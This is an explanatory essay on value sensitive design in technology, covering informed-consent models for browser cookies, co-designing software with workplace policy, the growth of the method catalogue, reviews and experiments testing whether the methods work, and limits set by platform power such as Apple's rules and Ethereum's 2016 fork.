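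If designers adopt an ethical theory, as Manders-Huits proposed, they have to defend their choice. Conwill and colleagues chose Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the common good, and used it to identify seven design patterns for social media. They then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners and found that, overall, the patterns expressed the intended virtues. This is evidence that designers can apply a moral tradition in concrete designs, but it doesn't give people who reject the tradition a reason to accept those designs.

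### Judging a design by a definition of consent

In the model for informed consent online, which researchers developed for the browser project, designers take their standard from ethics instead of a poll. The model, based partly on the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of research ethics, has six requirements:

- **Disclosure:** People receive accurate information about the benefits and harms they can reasonably expect.
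- **Comprehension:** They interpret that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** Nobody controls or coerces their decision.
- **Competence:** They have the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- **Agreement:** They have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.
- **No undue burden:** Giving consent does not distract them too much from what they are doing.

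Web browsers around 2000 fell well short of this standard. They gave users some information about cookies but not about the harms and benefits of accepting a particular one. Internet Explorer users who didn't want third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site they are visiting, had to decline them one at a time. The browsers could alert users when a site wanted to store a cookie, but not when it later wanted to use one, or why.

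The researchers modified the Mozilla browser to add a sidebar that listed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. A user could ignore the list or click on an entry to manage that cookie. User tests were mostly positive. Users wanted to know when and why a site was using a cookie, but the web's basic communication protocol made this information hard to provide.

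Comprehension is hard to achieve even with a familiar symbol. When researchers asked people to draw a secure web connection, some drew a protected place instead of protected data in transit. Browsers' padlock icon may have encouraged this mistake. Friedman and Hendry suggest that an armored car, which the researchers didn't test, might convey the idea better. They also acknowledge that good ways to inform people without burdening them "remain elusive" and that some remedies may have to come from regulation.

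The model also covers only the people the system asks for consent. In the phone-monitoring story, even if Paul had read a perfect disclosure and agreed to every term, Jon would still have had no say in what Paul learned from Ben's phone.

### Designing the rules along with the software

Sometimes changing the rules around the software resolves a tension between values that no version of the software could. Friedman, Hendry and Borning call designing the two together "co-evolution of technology and social structure".

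At the software company, Miller's team had to balance reputation, privacy and employees' awareness of one another's work. It considered two technical features, anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used a contribution, as well as a management policy on whether annual performance reviews should reward contributions. These decisions depend on each other, because a company can't easily reward an employee for an anonymous post, and an employee who expects managers to read every question may never ask one. Friedman and colleagues report that the features and policies together addressed the concerns of both contributors and people asking questions.

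Another team wrote a privacy addendum to an open-source license for a mobile phone application that used people's locations. Open-source licenses let other developers change the code, so a developer could remove a privacy feature from a later version. The researchers decided what the addendum should require by combining the consent model with a threat analysis, a standard security technique for finding ways someone could misuse a system.

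The two analyses only partly overlapped. The team used the consent model to work out what users should learn about the use of their location, and when and how they should agree to it. It used the threat analysis to recognize that victims of domestic violence would be in danger if someone discovered where they were, and that deleting data could shorten the period of risk. The team dropped some recommendations as impractical, such as checking over the internet whether a person was competent to consent. Legal staff turned the rest into license terms. The protection these terms provide depends on whether later developers follow them and whether someone acts when they don't.

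Teams should expect to revise both rules and software, because new value tensions often appear once a system is in use. Friedman and colleagues advise building software that developers can easily change. UrbanSim's developers did this so that they could add new measures of land use, transportation and the environment. For any system that releases personal information, Friedman and colleagues recommend providing a way to turn the release off and making sure people can be confident that it is off.

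## How the catalogue has grown, who uses it and whether it works

Friedman and Hendry expanded the survey into the third chapter of their 2019 book, which lists seventeen methods. These include all fourteen of the original methods, a few under slightly different names. The second edition, which the Value Sensitive Design Lab announced in 2026, has twenty-two.

| Added | Method | What a team does with it |
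|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stakeholder tokens | Labels small figures as stakeholders and arranges them to show relationships |
| 2019 | Multi-lifespan timeline | Places past and imagined events on a line 200 years long |
| 2019 | Multi-lifespan co-design | Designs with stakeholders for a generation ahead |
| 2026 | Data statements | Documents a language dataset, including whose language it contains |
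| 2026 | Diverse voices | Asks people from overlooked groups to comment on a draft technology policy |
| 2026 | Values hierarchy | Breaks a general value down into norms and then design requirements |
| 2026 | Metaphor Cards | Uses metaphors to see a technology in new ways |
| 2026 | Security Cards | Thinks up ways someone could attack or misuse a system |

Stakeholder tokens are wooden peg dolls. Participants label one for each stakeholder group, including groups that usually have no say, and stand them on a large sheet of paper. They might put core stakeholders in the middle and peripheral ones at the edge, or turn two dolls away from each other and draw a broken line between them to show a conflict. The tokens make the ranking visible so that others can dispute it, but participants still use their own judgment to decide who belongs in the middle.

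Each of the three methods from 2019 has one key citation, and the lead author each time is Daisy Yoo, a former student at the lab. So the catalogue was still growing mostly through the work of people connected to the lab.

### Designing for the next generation

The 2017 survey treats multi-lifespan design only as theory and does not include multi-lifespan co-design among its fourteen methods. The theory concerns problems that people are unlikely to solve within one lifetime, such as recovering from genocide or regrowing an old forest. Companies typically design an information system in three to six months and consider it obsolete after five years, which leaves little time to work on such problems.

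In *Multi-lifespan Design Thinking*, Yoo, Derthick and colleagues (2016) turned the theory into two methods and tried them with members of the Rwandan diaspora in the United States. According to Friedman and Hendry, the participants came from Rwanda and elsewhere in the African Great Lakes region and were asked to imagine information systems that could support justice and healing after the 1994 genocide.

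They began with a timeline more than 13 feet long, running from 100 years in the past to 100 years in the future. In this method, the researchers fill in 10 to 15 past events beforehand. Each participant sticks on a piece of tape representing a lifespan of about 75 years, then adds notes for other past events and possible events in the next century. Social changes go in the top half and technological ones in the bottom half.

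Groups of three or four then designed a system for use 20 years later. To keep people thinking that far ahead, the method includes prompts about their future selves or about the time when their children will be as old as they are now. One sketch shows a reconciliation process in 2015, 2020 and 2035. One story follows a rape survivor's steps toward healing over 20 years.

This work shows, as Friedman and Hendry say, that participants thought across generations, but nobody can yet know whether the proposed systems would help Rwandans in 2035. Participants also had to speak for people who were still children or not yet born, and who may want something else.

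Value dams and flows remains the only one of the seventeen methods meant to resolve value tensions, though Friedman and Hendry add two strategies in their chapter on theory. One is to look for a design that people can accept for different reasons. For instance, a system that runs the dishwasher and water heater at off-peak times may suit both a household that wants to save money and one that wants to save energy.

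The other is to pause, in the hope that better ideas will come or circumstances will change. But pausing favors people who benefit from the present arrangement over those who don't. Friedman and Hendry make the designer responsible for deciding between the values.

### What people take from the catalogue

Few users use every method in the catalogue. *Methods*, the University of Washington teaching text, simplifies four for the classroom: stakeholder analysis, value source analysis, the co-evolution of technology and social structure, and value scenarios. In its health-records example, doctors may want to decide for their patients, patients may want to check their own records, and engineers want the records to be secure.

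Students then consider software features and social rules together. The sample answer pairs software that highlights drug names to prevent mistakes with a penalty for doctors who enter data wrongly. A class could ask whether doctors who fear a penalty would hide their errors. But in a short exercise, students guess who holds which values, so they learn the procedure without finding out whether they were right.

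Working engineers have even less time. On a 2026 podcast, Friedman described people who say they are engineers, not moral philosophers, and who find the idea of moral imagination paralyzing. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), the response was to try to develop a toolkit they could use quickly and confidently. Hendry recommended that teams write working definitions of their values as a way of "unparalyzing yourself".

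These engineers can also choose from many competing methods. Chivukula, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 63 in *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods*. They note earlier research criticizing such work for often fitting poorly with real workplaces. They analyzed only the creators' descriptions of the methods, so their collection gives little evidence of which ones designers find useful.

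Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, tried to make the methods fit the work of one kind of team. They combined several of them into a workshop kit for people who build chatbots and voice assistants, including ones based on large language models. The workshop has three activities. In each, the developers and the outside stakeholders first work separately and then bring their results together:

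1. Stakeholders write value scenarios while developers list what the technology can do. The two groups match needs with capabilities and discuss whatever is left over.
2. Stakeholders identify and rank the values behind the matches, and developers turn the matches into design requirements. Everyone then decides which requirements to keep, using value dams and flows.
3. Both groups draft conversations with the future chatbot and act them out.

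The second activity changes dams and flows considerably. The whole group discusses each requirement, and can modify it, until the participants reach a consensus, whereas the original method applies a threshold to people's separate answers. Discussion lets people explain an objection and find a way around it. But it may weaken the protection that the dam was meant to give small minorities, because a lone objector now has to speak up in front of the developers and hold out against them. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't fully address differences in power between participants. A private vote before the discussion would be an easy safeguard.

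Sadek and colleagues describe the kit and how they plan to evaluate it, but report no results. They intend to interview workshop participants and to give the chatbot's future users two scripts, one from the workshop and one written by a professional with the same brief but without the framework. The users will rate how well each script reflects the intended values and the users' own. Few projects in this field have planned such a comparison. However, with only one script of each type, a difference in ratings could simply reflect the writers' skill.

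### What projects reported before the survey

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, examined how closely earlier projects had followed the approach. For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, they searched four online libraries and the Value Sensitive Design Lab's website for work from 1996 to 2016. They found 229 publications and could open 219. Of these, 106 used none of the three kinds of investigation (conceptual, empirical and technical). Another 63 only analyzed values as concepts, 22 dealt with individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions. The remaining 17 were projects that had developed a technology using all three kinds.

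| What the project's publication reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to support the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods in enough detail to reproduce | 11 |
| Possible value tensions | 7 |
| Going back and forth between the investigations | 4 |
| A specific way of identifying stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured method for dealing with tensions | 1 |

Winkler and Spiekermann call the lack of iteration "alarming" and advise teams that have time for only one round to study people before turning to the technology. Seven of the 17 went straight from concepts to technical work and checked the values with people afterward.

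These figures cover only what researchers reported, and they may have done more. CodeCOOP, which used value dams and flows, was the only project counted as having a structured method for tensions. But Friedman and Hendry report that the phone-monitoring study by Czeskis and colleagues, also among the 17, used the same method to decide which data about teenagers not to collect. Either the count is slightly low or the reviewers found that study's account not detailed enough to reproduce.

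The founders' influence is also strong here. Friedman or Borning co-authored nine of the 17 publications, including three of the four that reported iteration. The reviewers included everything on the lab's website, which may partly explain this. Even so, independent teams had produced few complete examples by 2016.

The review stops a year before the survey appeared, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the survey helped. To find out, someone would have to repeat the count for later projects and work out whether any improvement came from the survey or from something else, such as stricter journals.

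### From new concerns to better results

Popularity doesn't show that a method works. It helps to ask separately whether these methods bring up concerns that a team would have missed, whether those concerns change the design, and whether people are better off as a result. There is less evidence on the second question than on the first, and least on the third.

Many studies have found new concerns. For example, Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, used stakeholder and value analysis to examine software that displays a class's online discussion as a network. They found several problems, even though students had already taken part in design workshops for the tool. The layout puts the least active students at the edge of the picture, where classmates can identify them. This helps a teacher spot who is dropping out of the discussion, but it may embarrass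 the students. The tool also enlarges posts that already have many comments, which draws even more attention to them.

Chen and Zhu suggested that a future version let students hide their names from classmates and use some of the search filters that only teachers had. The concerns behind these suggestions came from the researchers' own analysis, so students might have minded some features less than Chen and Zhu expected, or objected to others.

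In their other case, stakeholders did influence the design. The English Wikipedia has about 2,000 WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve articles on a topic, and a team including Zhu wanted software to recommend new editors to the projects. The team first surveyed 59 members of 17 projects. Organizers objected to a system that would find and invite newcomers automatically. They also preferred people with some editing experience, while the wider Wikipedia community was more concerned with helping complete beginners.

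The team therefore built a list that gave a reason for each recommendation and left it to the organizer to send invitations. The list ranked beginners and more experienced newcomers separately so that beginners would not be overlooked. For six months the researchers sent weekly recommendations and revised the system in response to comments. For example, they changed one algorithm to recommend only people who had made at least five relevant edits in the previous month.

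This is good evidence that asking stakeholders can change how an algorithm works. It is weaker evidence for the catalogue, because the team built its own five-stage process from the general principles of value sensitive design, and any researcher in human-computer interaction would recognize the steps. Organizers and invited editors responded well to the system, which shows that they accepted it but not that it helps keep newcomers on Wikipedia, the problem that prompted the project.

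CodeCOOP comes closer to a practical result. The unit it was built for adopted it, and management then released it across an organization of more than 30,000 software engineers. Friedman and Hendry count the wider release as further evidence of success. Systems of this type often fail because nobody contributes, so adoption was an achievement. But managers can like a system for reasons unrelated to employees' privacy or reputation, so adoption alone doesn't show that the design protected either.

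Few controlled experiments have tested the results of value sensitive design. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn, 2024) reports one, which followed workshops with patients on how they felt about sharing medical data for research. The work drew on value sensitive design and on participatory design, a related tradition in which the people affected by a design help make it. The researchers asked 227 people, recruited online, to imagine using a health data platform and choose among data-sharing options. They then prompted everyone to reflect and let them change their choices.

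One group answered a privacy questionnaire before choosing, and saw a prompt showing how well each person's choices matched their answers. A second group also answered the questionnaire first but saw only a general prompt. A third saw the general prompt and answered the questionnaire at the end. The researchers measured the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their final choices, where zero meant a perfect match.

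| Group | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire first, prompt about the person's own values | 0.54 |
| Questionnaire first, general prompt | 0.56 |
| General prompt, questionnaire last | 0.62 |

The value-centered prompt did significantly better than the general prompt with the questionnaire last (p = 0.018). It did not do significantly better than the general prompt with the questionnaire first, so just asking people about privacy beforehand may account for much of the benefit. People's first and final choices did not differ significantly in any group. The researchers ran six tests of their main hypotheses without correcting for multiple testing, and the one significant result would not remain significant after a strict correction.

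The experiment tested one feature of one design and none of the catalogued methods. It still shows that researchers can define a result in terms of people's values and compare designs by it. Seven experts later reviewed a paper prototype and advised moving away from the calculated match and toward more personal reflection. Some worried that hospital patients would take the word "values" to mean blood values.

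The field's leaders know that this kind of evidence is scarce. In their 2021 paper on the field's grand challenges, Friedman and colleagues explain that early projects served as proofs of concept. Many people had claimed that designers could not deal with values explicitly, so a described process and a finished product counted as success. For the next stage they suggest four ways of evaluating the approach as a whole:

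- Show that it produces designs that support moral values in many fields.
- Show that stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of standard design.
- Apply it successfully where standard design has failed.
- Convince particular audiences that it works.

Comparisons of value sensitive design with standard design would be the most informative, since convincing an audience would show only that the approach is persuasive. Friedman and colleagues also want a collection of failed projects to set beside the successful ones. Without the failures, a reader can't tell how often a team follows the methods carefully and still produces a poor design.

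### When designers lack the power to act

Even a method that reliably identified the right changes would do little good if the team could not make them. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) argues that teams often cannot, because most software now depends on systems that someone else controls. A company making an iPhone app must work with Apple's programming interfaces, guidelines and approval process, which largely determine what "privacy" can mean in the app, whatever its stakeholders say.

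In 2017, for example, Apple stopped apps from reading the hardware addresses of devices connected to an iPhone. Some apps had used the addresses to work out people's locations without permission. The change protected users but broke apps that needed the addresses to provide network services. Their developers had no chance to propose a version of privacy that would have kept those services running. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a meaningful use of value sensitive design is "virtually non-viable" for app developers in this position. That seems too strong, since they concede that a developer can always collect less data. A developer can also decide whom to ask, what to explain and which features to leave out.

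Spreading power more widely creates a different difficulty, because a design team can analyze a tension between values perfectly and still be unable to impose its solution. No single company controls Ethereum, a network that records transactions on many computers. After an attacker took about $55 million in assets in 2016, the core developers wrote an update to reverse the theft, putting the restoration of trust ahead of the principle that nobody can alter past transactions. Most of the operators who keep the network running accepted the update, but a minority refused and continued with the old version as a separate network.

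Friedman and colleagues accept the basic criticism that value sensitive design has not directly addressed power. They write that many projects assumed existing policies and laws would support doing the right thing. They add that researchers hold power too, because they decide which stakeholders to hear and what counts as a finding.

One reply is that policy, in Friedman and colleagues' words, "is also something that is designed", so a team can try to change a rule that stands in its way, as CodeCOOP's designers did. Jacobs and colleagues see the same potential at a larger scale, because a platform owner that used value sensitive design to write its rules for developers would affect every app on the platform. They also want competition authorities to limit the dominance of the largest platforms, and oversight bodies to work with app developers to identify harmful practices.

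The reply is convincing when the team, or someone willing to listen to it, controls the rule. CodeCOOP's designers worked with a company that could change its own management policy. A small app company can't rewrite Apple's guidelines, though it can join others in pressing for changes, which has sometimes worked. If the problem is handed to government, officials must also decide whose values should win. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) examine government systems for sharing data, where officials must justify a binding decision to people who disagree about values. They find limits to how far value sensitive design can provide that justification.
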